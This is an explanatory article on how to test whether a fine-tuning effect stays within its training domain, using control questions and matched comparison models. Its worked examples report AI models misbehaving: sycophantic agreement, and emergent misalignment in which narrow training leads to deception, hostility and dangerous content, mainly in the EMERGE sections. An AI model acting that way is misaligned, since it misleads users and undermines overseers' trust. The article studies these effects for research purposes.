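# Domain selectivity in fine-tuning studies: testing whether a behaviour change stays in the training domain

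## Why a gain on the trained questions does not show a narrow change

A language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with their answers or a company's past replies to customers. The base model is the model before fine-tuning, even if its maker had already trained it to follow instructions. The training domain is the subject or task that the examples cover. Domain selectivity is the degree to which the model's behaviour changes more in that domain than outside it.

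The usual evidence for a change is a before-and-after comparison. A researcher writes test questions in the training domain, keeps them out of the training data, and gives them to both the base model and the fine-tuned model. The paired change for each question is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's, and most studies report the average paired change as the gain or loss. Pairing helps because a hard question is hard both times, so its difficulty cancels out in the subtraction.

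That average still depends on which questions the researcher happened to write. The standard error is the typical distance between such an average and its true value over many fresh draws of questions. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true change were zero. With a gain of 12 points and a standard error of 4, the interval runs from about 4 to 20 and the p-value is about 0.003, so the score very probably did rise. But measuring the gain on the trained questions more precisely would not show whether the score also rose in other domains.

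Results on the trained questions alone cannot distinguish a domain gain from a global shift, which is a change of similar size across domains. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model on tax questions with answers of one or two sentences, then marks the test answers by a rule that deducts points for every unsupported statement. The base model wrote four paragraphs and made a mistake in the third. The fine-tuned model writes one sentence, its score rises from 50 to 62, and the firm concludes that it has learned tax law. It may have, but a model that had only become terse could gain the same 12 points on medieval history, because a short answer has fewer places for a mistake. Similarly, a model that training has made readier to agree will score higher where the user's stated view is right and lower where it is wrong, whatever the subject. A model that has learned to voice opinions from political essays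 may also voice them about cookery.

### What short factual answers did to three small models

The tax firm is made up, but real training runs have changed models in a similar way. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, three instruction-following models with about four billion parameters or fewer. Each training run used 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from one of two domains, either technical documents on energy and engineering or biomedical articles published after the models' release. They then tested the models on 512 new wordings of questions about the taught facts. Three other models graded the answers, and an answer counted as correct when at least two of them rated all its core facts as supported.

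SmolLM3's accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 16.2% to 37.1%. Most of the taught facts were new to the model, so much of this gain is probably real learning. Shi and colleagues also ran five general tests unrelated to those facts. The table gives the average change over the six combinations of model and domain.

| Test | What the model has to do | Mean change (points) | Median words per answer, before → after |
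|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obey formal instructions, such as a required ending | −44.9 | 190 → 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reason through varied puzzles | −36.0 | 122 → 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Write working code | −30.5 | 46 → 23 |
| MATH-500 | Solve mathematics problems | −28.0 | 242 → 42 |
| MMLU | Pick one of four options, with no written answer | −0.4 | none |

The answers in the training data averaged about 30 tokens (word-pieces), while the base models' replies to general instructions averaged about 340. After fine-tuning, the models gave short answers everywhere. One prompt asked for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. The base SmolLM3 wrote 155 words, while the fine-tuned one wrote a single eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter, contrary to the instruction.

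Failed word counts explain only part of the loss. On IFEval, the pass rate fell by 11 points for length requirements and by about 55 points for format requirements such as lists and sections. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of replies from which the scoring program could extract no answer rose from 6% to 45%. MMLU scores hardly moved, probably because Shi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the four options, so the model never had to write anything. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge, but the way it answered had changed.

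Their remedy was to have each base model answer 9,600 general instructions once, then keep the model close to those answers while it learned the new facts. SmolLM3 trained this way gained 22.5 points on the biomedical questions, against 20.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. On IFEval it scored 67.5%, against 9.2%. The first model followed instructions about as well as it had before training, while the second could barely follow them. A researcher who had tested only the biomedical questions would have had almost no way to tell the two apart.

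The judging records also contain slight evidence of the tax firm's mistake. Of the base models' 235 correct biomedical answers, 106 also contained claims that the source did not support. After ordinary fine-tuning, 35 of 570 did. Under a stricter rule that requires every designated detail and allows no unsupported claims, SmolLM3's gain grows from 20.9 points to 30.5. Some of that increase may well come from terseness rather than new knowledge, but the study did not try to separate the two. Doing so would require a second model trained on matched data that is equally short but lacks the new facts.

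The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The models are small and were trained for only 300 steps. The six combinations share their general test questions, so they are not independent confirmations, and ordinary fine-tuning was run only once in each. The direction is still hard to doubt, because IFEval fell by at least 33 points every time. It is less clear that shorter answers themselves cause the harm. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those that shortened their answers more also lost more accuracy, but this is a correlation across a mixture of training methods. One variant also kept its mathematics answers at full length and still lost 4.3 points on them.

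Earlier work found that fine-tuning changes a model's topic and style preferences faster than its factual knowledge. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They had ChatGPT rewrite test passages so that only the topic, only the style or only the facts changed, then measured how much likelier one version became than the other. Preferences for biomedical topics and academic style accounted for most of the total change, both on the abstracts and on general web text. The models picked up much of that preference within the first ten thousand abstracts, and could do so with very few trainable parameters. They learned facts slowly, and this accounted for a small part of the total change. These models are now several generations old, and the study measured the probability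 of given passages rather than the quality of answers, but the result gives some reason to expect that training on one domain will ordinarily shift a model's behaviour outside it too.

### The control domain as a negative control

To detect a global shift, researchers can ask both models a second set of questions from a control domain, a subject outside the training domain. Scores on these questions should not change if the effect is confined to the training domain. Epidemiologists have a well-developed version of this method, called the negative control outcome. They borrowed it from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without the key ingredient or measure something the treatment cannot affect.

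The closest medical parallel to fine-tuning is detection bias, in which a treatment affects how often an outcome is recorded. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, point out that even in a randomised trial, people who know which treatment they received may behave differently, see doctors more often, and so receive more diagnoses. In their example, people vaccinated against covid-19 may be more or less likely to get tested when they cough. Influenza causes similar symptoms and leads to similar tests, but a covid vaccine has no plausible effect on it. If recorded covid falls among the vaccinated and recorded influenza does not, the fall is more likely due to the vaccine than to less testing.

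The epidemiological case maps fairly directly onto fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the treatment, what the model knows or favours in the training domain is the true outcome, and the score is the recorded outcome. Answering habits such as length, format and readiness to agree correspond to test-seeking, because fine-tuning changes them and they affect the score. Unlike a patient's eagerness to get tested, which is a nuisance to the epidemiologist, a model's new terseness is a real effect of the training that every user will encounter. A change in a control domain is therefore evidence about the model as well as about the measurement.

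Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, state two conditions for a valid control. The treatment must have no causal effect on it, and it must share the bias structure of the outcome of interest. For a fine-tuned model, the no-effect condition means that the content of the training does not reach the control questions. The shared-bias condition means that any global change in answering moves the control scores as it moves the training-domain scores. A little algebra shows what each one buys. Let $\bar d_T$ and $\bar d_C$ be the mean paired changes in the training and control domains, and write

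$$\bar d_T = e + g, \qquad \bar d_C = s + \lambda g .$$

Here $e$ is the effect special to the training domain, $g$ is the global shift as it appears there, $s$ is whatever the training content does to the control questions, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the global shift that the control scores pick up. The difference between the two changes is the interaction contrast:

$$\bar d_T - \bar d_C = e - s + (1-\lambda)\,g .$$

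The contrast equals the domain effect $e$ when none of that effect leaks into the control ($s = 0$) and the control picks up all of any global shift ($\lambda = 1$). Otherwise, the contrast can be too low or too high. If the true domain effect is 12 points and 6 points leak into the control, the contrast is 6, which is too low. If a purely global shift is 12 points and the control picks up half of it, the contrast is also 6, even though the domain effect is zero.

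The no-effect condition fails most simply when the two sets of questions overlap in content. For example, a pharmacology quiz is not a suitable control for a model trained on biomedical articles. The condition can also fail with no visible overlap, because models generalise in ways their trainers did not plan. In emergent misalignment, for instance, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

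A failure of the shared-bias condition is easier to overlook. MMLU in the experiment of Shi and colleagues is an example. If it had been the only control, it would have shown a change of 0.4 points, and the researcher would have reported a gain confined to the training domain even though the models could no longer write a letter. Núñez and Matthews describe the same error in a study of a heart drug that raises blood potassium, where the investigators used bone fractures as the control. High potassium is usually found only through a blood test, so closer monitoring finds more of it, but a broken bone brings the patient to hospital regardless. They suggest using another laboratory value instead, such as cholesterol. The equivalent for a language model is to have it answer the control questions in the same form, under the same prompt and marking rule, as the questions in the training domain.

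Even then $\lambda$ may not be 1. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, call the assumption of equal bias in the control and the main outcome "restrictive and probably unrealistic", especially when the two have different scales. They add that opposing biases can cancel. Terse answers might lose marks for missing detail and gain as many for having fewer errors, leaving the control score unchanged even though every answer had changed. No statistical test settles whether the bias is shared, so researchers have to argue that it is, and they often don't. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 medical papers with negative controls in which only 4.3% explained why their authors believed the bias was shared. Bots and colleagues recommend naming the suspected bias and its expected direction before looking at the data. For a fine-tuning study, this could be one sentence in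 the plan, for instance that answers will probably get shorter and that this should lower both scores.

### Four patterns in a two-by-two table

With two domains and two time points, the results are four average scores. Each row below gives an invented set of these scores, and every row has the same 12-point gain in the training domain.

| Pattern | Training domain | Control domain | Interaction contrast |
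|---|---|---|---|
| Confined change | 50 → 62 | 50 → 50 | 12 |
| Global shift | 50 → 62 | 50 → 62 | 0 |
| Spillover that fades with distance | 50 → 62 | near: 50 → 56; far: 50 → 51 | 6 and 11 |
| Opposite directions | 50 → 62 | 50 → 42 | 20 |

Spillover means any change outside the training domain, even if it is smaller than the change inside. To tell whether it fades with distance from the training subject, a researcher needs at least two control domains, one close to that subject and one remote. With only the close domain, fading spillover could not be distinguished from a confined change combined with a mild global shift, and with only the remote one, it would be mistaken for a confined change.

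The opposite-directions row is the most likely to mislead a reader who looks only at the last column. The model got much worse outside its training domain, but its contrast is the largest of the four, and readers may take a large contrast as a sign of selectivity. For example, after ordinary biomedical training, SmolLM3's domain score rose by 20.9 points and its IFEval score fell by 61.7, for a contrast of about 83. With MMLU as the control, the same training run gives a contrast of about 22 and looks like a confined change. Points on different tests are not strictly the same unit, so neither figure deserves much weight as a measure of size. But the two controls lead to opposite conclusions about how far the training reached, and readers can see this only if the four scores behind each contrast are reported next to it.

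## Choosing the control questions

The firm that fine-tuned a model on tax questions could use employment law, medieval history, or simple facts such as whether water contains hydrogen as its control domain. All three lie outside the training domain, but they could lead to three different conclusions about the same model. Control questions must be the right distance from the training subject and match the training-domain questions in form. They also need headroom, which is the room a score has to move before it reaches its ceiling or floor, and their content must be absent from the training data.

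### Distance from the training subject

It is easier to believe that training should not affect the control answers when the control subject is remote from the training domain. Tax answers should teach a model nothing about the Crusades, so if the history score rises as much as the tax score, the content of the training is an unlikely cause. Employment law is a worse control in this respect because some of what the model learned about tax, such as how to read a statute, may help there. A researcher who finds a gain cannot tell useful transfer from a new answering habit. But the behaviour change is also most likely to spread to employment law, and the firm's customers are more likely to ask about that than about the Crusades. To promise that the model's other legal answers have not changed, the firm has to test other legal questions.

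Easy factual questions are appealing as controls mostly for practical reasons. Each has one right answer, so marking takes little effort and doesn't depend on a grader's taste. Training on tax also shouldn't change the answers. The drawback is that a model may be so confident in its answers that even a real global shift doesn't change them.

For a worked example of controls at several distances, a researcher can look at a benchmark for editing models. von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, have a large language model change the behaviour of a small one, Gemma 3 4B, by rewriting some of its weights (the numbers that training normally sets). One task is to replace an outdated fact, and another is to make the small model answer in French unless the user asks for something else. This is not fine-tuning, but the researchers face the same problem afterwards, and each of their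 30 test cases has three groups of controls:

- General controls are 64 questions on arithmetic, common facts and exact copying, with no connection to the edit.
- Nearby controls test related answers. For an updated fact, they cover other attributes of the same person or company, neighbouring entities, and unrelated uses of the words in the new answer.
- Override controls give an explicit instruction against the new default, such as a request for another language.

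The nearby group of control questions comes from earlier work on editing single facts. According to von Csefalvay and colleagues, the tests published with ROME, a 2022 editing method, separately measured whether the edit succeeded, whether it held under other wordings, and whether it stayed specific to the intended fact. CounterFact+, a 2023 benchmark, checks whether an edit changes related facts that should have stayed the same.

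One of the IWIBench edits shows why the groups need separate scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed the small model's answer about Intel's chief executive from Pat Gelsinger to Lip-Bu Tan, then wrote in its closing message that the edit could affect answers about earlier Intel chiefs. Yet across all 30 cases, Astra's edits preserved 2,268 of 2,288 controls, or 99.1%. With 64 general controls per case, general questions probably account for 1,920 of the 2,288, so a few wrong answers about Intel would barely lower the percentage. The benchmark's reward uses the pooled figure, though IWIBench also reports nearby and override results separately.

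Override controls are rarer, and fine-tuning studies could use them more often. They help distinguish a changed default from a lost ability. If the tax model has become terse, the firm can ask for at least three paragraphs in some of the history questions. If the model then gives long answers again, the training has only changed what it does when nobody specifies a length. Shi and colleagues' small models failed this kind of test, because they broke explicit length and format instructions more often after fine-tuning.

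A study should have at least one near and one remote control, and ideally more than one subject at each distance. Human subject headings are only a guess at which subjects are close for a language model, and if each distance has only one subject, a single odd one could decide the result.

### Matching the form of the questions

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines a matched control as a condition "preserving a potential confound while changing the feature of interest". The definition was written for experiments that copy activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads, from one prompt into another, but it is also useful for fine-tuning studies. There, the feature of interest is the subject of the questions, and the potential confounds are everything else that a global shift could act on. The two sets of questions should therefore match in answer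 length, difficulty and sampling settings, as well as in form, prompt and marking rule.

A researcher can check much of this before any training by running the base model on both sets of questions and comparing its answer lengths and score distributions. If it writes 200 words about tax and 15 about history, the history answers can't get much shorter, so a shift towards terse answers will hardly show up in them.

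The same work describes counterbalanced prompts, which separate the content of a request from its format and its answer string. In a yes/no test, this could mean that the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions in each domain and "no" for the other half. Researchers should report the scores for the two halves separately, because a greater readiness to agree raises the score on the "yes" questions and lowers it on the "no" questions, and the average would hide this.

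*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) has a particularly well-matched control. Buchan tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever the user says, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct using activation steering, which changes no weights. Buchan averaged the model's activations separately for when it disagreed with a user and when it agreed, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model wrote new answers. In the test, a user states an opinion in a casual chat and asks whether the model agrees. Each of the 25 topics has two opposite opinions. On seven topics, including whether cats or dogs make better pets, the model usually agreed with both.

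The control was agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. The prompt and the yes/no format were the same, and agreement before steering was similar, at 93% on the seven sycophantic topics and 96% with the true statements. Steering cut sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with true statements by 14%, so it affected sycophancy far more, but not exclusively. The 96% appears to leave out one of the six facts, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model affirmed only 55% of the time. Over all six facts, steering cut agreement by 20%.

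Before steering, the model agreed with false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time, and this did not change after steering. If these statements had been the only control, steering would wrongly have looked perfectly specific.

Buchan then repeated part of the test under other prompts, at half the steering strength. The neutral prompt left out the casual friend, and the expert prompt was a request for an honest expert assessment.

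| Prompt | Agreement on three matters of taste, before → after | Agreement with three true statements, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93.3% → 41.1% | 100% → 96.6% |
| Neutral | 5.0% → 0.0% | 100% → 70.0% |
| Expert | 1.7% → 1.7% | 100% → 93.3% |

Steering looks almost selective under the casual prompt. Under the neutral prompt, it reduces agreement with true statements more than it reduces sycophancy, and the interaction contrast goes from about −49 points to +25. Part of this reversal occurs because the model showed almost no sycophancy under the neutral prompt, so steering had little to remove. The casual setting may also partly protect the model's agreement with facts, as Buchan suggests. However, the control figures rest on ten answers to each of three statements, so the 30-point fall could come almost entirely from one statement. Whatever the explanation, researchers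 should test both domains under the prompt that users will send and at least one other.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) studies models trained to ignore misleading hints in a prompt, and tests them with helpful hints too. The training made the models follow hints less, but it did not make them better at telling helpful hints from misleading ones. Testing only with misleading hints would have made the training look successful.

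### Headroom, and why easy facts may not move

The clearest worked example of headroom also comes from an intervention on activations. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can notice tampering with its activations. They added a pattern for a concept such as "bread" to the model's middle layers while it processed a first exchange, then removed it. Next, they asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and measured the probability that its next word was "yes".

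The injection may simply make the model say "yes" more often, whatever the question. To test this, the researchers asked the model 34 unrelated questions in the same way. The table lists the largest changes for the prompt that correctly described the intervention. The researchers paired that prompt with several background texts, one at a time, and the results differed between them.

| Kind of question | Number | Example | Largest change in probability of "yes" (points) |
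|---|---|---|---|
| Certain no | 16 | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | under 0.2 |
| Certain yes | 8 | Is 2 + 2 equal to 4? | under 0.2 |
| Ambiguous | 6 | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 |
| Confusing (the answer is no, but many people get it wrong) | 4 | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 |
| Introspective | 1 | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 |

The 24 certain questions are not enough as controls because their answers could hardly have moved. With them alone, the comparison would be 39.1 points against less than 0.2, which looks more decisive than it is. A question that already gets "yes" almost every time cannot reveal a bias towards "yes", and one that almost never gets "yes" will rise noticeably only if the bias is very large. For example, if a disturbance multiplies the odds of "yes" by seven, a question at 50% rises to 88%, while one at 0.1% rises only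 to 0.7%.

The six ambiguous questions are probably better evidence against the sceptic than the 24 certain ones. With the most effective background text, the introspective answer rose from 0.8% to 39.9%, which multiplies its odds by about 80. The same increase in odds would have taken "yes" on an ambiguous question from 50% to about 99%, but the ambiguous questions moved by at most 8 percentage points. On a certain question where "yes" started at 0.001%, it would have reached only 0.08%, so that question would have passed the test even if the sceptic were right. This calculation is rough because it treats averages over nine concepts as single probabilities.

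The results for the confusing questions are harder to dismiss. With several of the background texts, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the introspective question did, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the injection may interact with the model's uncertainty. They say that these controls rule out simple explanations but don't establish introspection, and they rely on further evidence, such as the model's ability to pick out the injected concept. Four questions are also very few to base these conclusions on.

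In a side experiment, the same team injected a pattern taken from a model with emergent misalignment. Averaged over the prompts, the probability of "yes" rose by 2.0 points on the introspective questions and by 16.6 points on the ambiguous controls, so the team did not claim detection. If the only controls had been questions about well-established facts, the 2.0-point rise might have been mistaken for a weak effect.

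A strong enough disturbance changes a model's answers even to easy questions. In tests on Mistral 22B and smaller models, *Introspection or confusion?* found the same pattern for a control question as for the introspective one, across layers and steering strengths, and attributed both to noise that affects every yes/no question. A stable score on easy facts therefore rules out severe disruption of the model, but not a milder global shift.

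A fine-tuning study can fix this by running the base model several times on a large pool of candidate questions and keeping those it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. An average accuracy of 50% is not enough, because the model could always get half the questions right and always get the other half wrong. The training-domain questions need the same check, as the neutral prompt in Buchan's study showed. Some easy factual questions are still worth including to detect gross damage to the model.

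Selecting only questions that the base model answered correctly makes sense when the aim is to detect damage, as in IWIBench's count of preserved controls. But scores on these questions can only fall, so this selection would miss the tax firm's problem. If answers are sampled randomly, the base model will also have got some right by luck, and its score will drop on a second run even without fine-tuning. Von Csefalvay and colleagues avoid this by always taking the model's most likely next word. Researchers who sample answers can use one set of base-model runs to choose the questions and a fresh set to measure the baseline.

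### Keeping the training data out of the controls

Most researchers make sure that no test question occurs in the training data. One test set in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, for instance, covers 465 questions and shares none with training. However, a new question can still share a subject with the training data. A control question on inheritance, for example, overlaps with a training set that contains a few answers about wills.

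EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment, probably has the strictest published rule for choosing control questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues presented it in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026). It has 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. Domingues and colleagues count misbehaviour as emergent only if it appears outside the training domain, so they had to decide which questions lie outside it. For a model trained on insecure code, for example, a request for malware is close to the training task, even though it seems to test general harmfulness.

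The researchers had GPT-5 assign every question to one of 15 categories, made up of 14 subjects, such as health or law, and "other". When GPT-5's confidence was below 0.6, they ran it five times and took the majority label, and they later reviewed all the labels by hand. Before testing a fine-tuned model, they dropped every question whose subject matched its training data. Ten of the 13 training sets have one obvious subject, such as wrong advice about cars. The other three train a behaviour (malice, hallucination or sycophancy) across many subjects, so the researchers labelled each training example and excluded any subject that appeared even once. Only three of the 10,099 examples in the sycophancy set are about law, but they still dropped every legal question when testing models trained on that set.

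For the ten narrow sets, between 86% and 99.9% of the questions remain. For the three broad ones, only 50% to 54% remain, and the losses are very uneven across behaviours. After training on malice, the benchmark keeps 24 of its 400 questions on hallucination, 68 of 400 on sycophancy, and one of 400 on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Domingues and colleagues leave out any behaviour with fewer than 100 questions, so their average for a broad training set covers five behaviours instead of eight, and comparing a broad set with a narrow one partly means comparing different tests. As a check, they ranked the eight models again using only questions that remain for all the relevant training sets. The new ranking agreed well with the original (a rank correlation of 0.905), but it too covers only five behaviours.

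The rule also has a gap, because the category "other" never triggers an exclusion. All the questions on abusive content, hostility to humans and discrimination, about 1,200 in total, have that label, as do 1,475 of the 4,681 examples in the malice set. The labelling instructions put requests for insults under "other", so a training example that insults someone would not exclude any questions about abuse. Domingues and colleagues have a partial safeguard in their comparison models, but these cannot show whether a particular question is too close to the training data. Checking this requires searching the "other" examples for close matches to the control questions, or reading a few hundred of the examples.

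A smaller study may have too few questions left if it drops half of them. Three legal examples in ten thousand probably teach a model very little law, so a researcher could exclude only subjects that make up at least, say, 1% of the training data, and also report the result under the strict rule. If the two results differ, the researcher can start looking for a leak in the questions that only the looser rule keeps.

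## Adding a comparison model trained on matched data

Suppose the tax firm's model gains 12 points on tax after fine-tuning, while its score on a well-matched history test does not change. The change stays within tax, but the firm still can't say what caused it. The training examples contained correct tax law. They also contained thousands of short answers in one style, and a model could score higher just by learning to open with the tax year.

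A change in the control domain is just as hard to explain. If the history score also changes, the effect of the examples' content may have spread, or any fine-tuning of that kind may have changed the score. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, although their activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. A researcher who saw the same change after training on insecure code might have attributed it to the code.

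Researchers add a comparison model by fine-tuning a second copy of the base model in the same way, on matched data that lacks the ingredient under study. For the tax firm, that ingredient is new tax law. The firm could keep every question in its training set, have the base model answer them, and edit those answers to match the expert ones in length and layout. Both models would then be trained on the same format, but only the model trained on the expert answers would learn any new law.

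### Two models by two domains

Testing both models in both domains gives four paired changes. Each row below shows invented changes, in points, that would fit one explanation of the firm's gain.

| Explanation | Expert answers: tax | Expert answers: history | Comparison model: tax | Comparison model: history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned tax law | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model learned the format of tax answers | +12 | 0 | +12 | 0 |
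| The content changed answers on every subject | +12 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| Any training on short answers raises every score | +12 | +12 | +12 | +12 |

Learning tax law and learning the format produce identical results in the model trained on expert answers, so no choice of control questions could distinguish them. Control questions also can't distinguish content that affects every domain from a general effect of training on short answers. Learning tax law is unlikely to improve a model's answers about history, but in emergent misalignment the content of narrow training does appear to affect behaviour on unrelated subjects. Researchers have to rule out a general effect of training before they can attribute that change to the content.

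Real results are usually mixtures, and the equations for the interaction contrast need one more term to describe them. Let $c$ be the effect of the content in the training domain, and $f$ the effect of practising that domain's questions and format. Together they make up the earlier domain effect $e$. As before, $g$ is the global shift, $\lambda$ is the fraction of it that the control scores pick up, and $s$ is the content's effect on the control questions. The model trained on the full data changes by

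$$\bar d_T = c + f + g, \qquad \bar d_C = s + \lambda g ,$$

and the comparison model, marked with a prime, changes by

$$\bar d'_T = f + g, \qquad \bar d'_C = \lambda g .$$

Subtracting one model from the other within each domain leaves

$$\bar d_T - \bar d'_T = c, \qquad \bar d_C - \bar d'_C = s .$$

The fraction $\lambda$ no longer appears, so researchers with two models don't have to argue, as they did with one, that the control questions reflect all of any global shift. Suppose the firm's model gains 12 points on tax and 3 on history, while the comparison model gains 7 and 3. The interaction contrast for the firm's model alone is 9 points, but the new tax law accounts for only 5 points of its gain on tax and none of its gain on history.

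In exchange, the design assumes that $f$ and $g$ are each the same size in both models. Matching the data is meant to make that true.

*Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how advocacy on Wikipedia affects language models, includes a small two-by-two comparison. The researchers trained one model on text about animal welfare and another on control text, then measured the perplexity of both models on both kinds of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower value means the model predicts the text better.

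| Test text | Base model | Trained on animal welfare | Trained on control text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 11.9 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Control | 15.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 |

Here each model serves as the comparison for the other, and each improved only on its own kind of text. Each also became about 4% worse on the other kind, which may be a small general side effect of the training. The animal-welfare model's reported 32% advantage on its own text is relative to the other fine-tuned model, so that model's decline slightly inflates it. Relative to the base model, the improvement is 29%. The experiment shows that the learning was specific to the topic. To find out whether the advocacy also mattered, the researchers would need comparison text that is about animals but contains no advocacy.

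### The same prompts with good and bad answers

The emergent-misalignment benchmark EMERGE pairs 12 of its 13 harmful training sets with a twin that has the same prompts but well-behaved answers. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on every set and every twin, once each, with the same settings. They write in two places that the two models in a pair shared a random seed, and in a third that the seeds differed. Whether the seeds matched probably makes little difference to averages over nearly a hundred pairs.

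The benchmark drops questions from the training domain, so these pairs fill only the control-domain half of the two-by-two, which is the half needed to measure spillover. The table gives the average shift for each behaviour, which is the rise in misbehaviour divided by the largest possible rise. For example, a rise from 20% to 40% is a shift of 0.25 (20 points out of a possible 80).

| Behaviour | After misaligned answers | After well-behaved answers | Difference |
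|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.214 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.191 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |

The comparison models were tested on the same prompts, many of which invite bad behaviour, and hardly changed on most behaviours. This is good evidence against the idea that any fine-tuning makes a model easier to provoke.

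Lost ability is a more serious worry for hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, because the judges compare each answer with a reference, so a model that has only forgotten a fact can appear to misbehave. Averaged over the four, the shift was 0.261 for the models trained on misaligned answers and −0.023 for the comparison models. On tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, the models trained on misaligned answers lost 1.36 points on average and the comparison models gained 0.14. Domingues and colleagues argue that a gap of 1.5 points in ability is too small to explain a gap of 0.28 in behaviour. The correlations between lost ability and the four shifts support this, since none was stronger than 0.27. The argument is weaker for individual models such as Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest behaviour shift of the eight and also lost 6.7 points of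 ability. Domingues and colleagues accept that part of its score may reflect that loss.

Although the comparison models' average is about zero, their behaviour did change on deception. The deception prompts press a model to deny a fact it knows or has been given, and the base models gave in on 40% to 70% of them. Training on well-behaved answers made the models more honest, with a shift of −0.114. So about a fifth of the 0.543 difference comes from the comparison models getting better rather than from the others getting worse. Because the two kinds of training shifted behaviour in opposite directions, the difference between the models is larger than either shift, and readers need to see the change from the base model alongside it. On hostility to humans, the base models' rate was already below 1%, so training on good answers had almost no room to lower it.

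### What has to match

Insecure code, the training set in which researchers first found emergent misalignment, is the only one without a properly matched comparison set. Its comparison set consists of secure code and shares fewer than 5% of its prompts. Ministral-3-14B reached an average shift of 0.275 after training on the secure code, while no other comparison model in the study exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on code in general may cause part of this model's shift. Because the two sets use different prompts, they can't separate a general effect of code training from an effect of the particular requests, and with only one run they can't rule out chance.

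EMERGE includes another comparison set for insecure code, which its creators did not use in their main experiments. The answers in this set contain the same insecure code, but the user requests it for an explicitly educational purpose. Researchers can use the secure code set to test whether the flaws in the answers matter, and the educational set to test whether the user's reason for wanting the code matters. Each comparison tests only the feature that differs between the datasets, so researchers should decide which feature to test before they build the data.

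Sometimes researchers cannot make a twin and can match only the amount of training. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) studies defences, which are changes to a model that lower one risk, and cases where they raised another. To test whether any update would raise the second risk, the researchers fine-tuned the same base models on school mathematics with a matched training budget.

| Model and defence | Change in the other risk after the defence | Change after mathematics |
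|---|---|---|
| M1, NPO | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| M2, Unbias | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| M1, Unbias | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| M3, Task Vector | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In the last two cases, training on mathematics alone produced roughly a third of the rise, so a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed the whole rise to the defence. The researchers selected these four cases because the risk had gone up, so the defence figures are probably somewhat too high. Mathematics problems also differ from the defences' training data in almost every respect, so the comparison measures a general effect of updating the model, not the effect of a similar format.

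Training sets with equal amounts of text can still differ in other ways, such as how often the text repeats. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models trained on 500 million tokens of either safety-related text or ordinary web text near the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training. The safety collection held only 219 million tokens, so training went through it more than twice. To test whether this repetition mattered, the researchers trained again on a single pass through the collection. On three tests with harmful requests, that pass reproduced between 71% and all of the original difference from web text. On one of them, AdvBench, the scores were 11.8 after web text, 7.2 after repeated safety text and 7.9 after one pass. Repetition was therefore not the main cause. The single-pass models trained on less than half as much text as the web-trained ones, but if anything,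 that makes the result more convincing.

### Comparison models that other groups trained

Training a second model takes as much compute as training the first, but a study can instead download one that is already trained. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned models on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices that people made in 160 psychological experiments. To check that the gain came from the human choices rather than from fine-tuning itself, they tested four families of models that other groups had fine-tuned. Hermes and Nemotron are general assistants or reasoners, and Be.FM and Socrates were trained on other data about human behaviour.

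The score is the average negative log-likelihood of the participants' choices, so it is lower when the model gave those choices a higher probability. Giving every option equal probability would score about 1.

| Base family and size | Before tuning | Tuned on Psych-101 | Tuned on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.64 | Hermes 0.87, Socrates 8.65 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.92 | 0.64 | Hermes 0.98, Nemotron 1.43, Be.FM 0.99, Socrates 15.07 |
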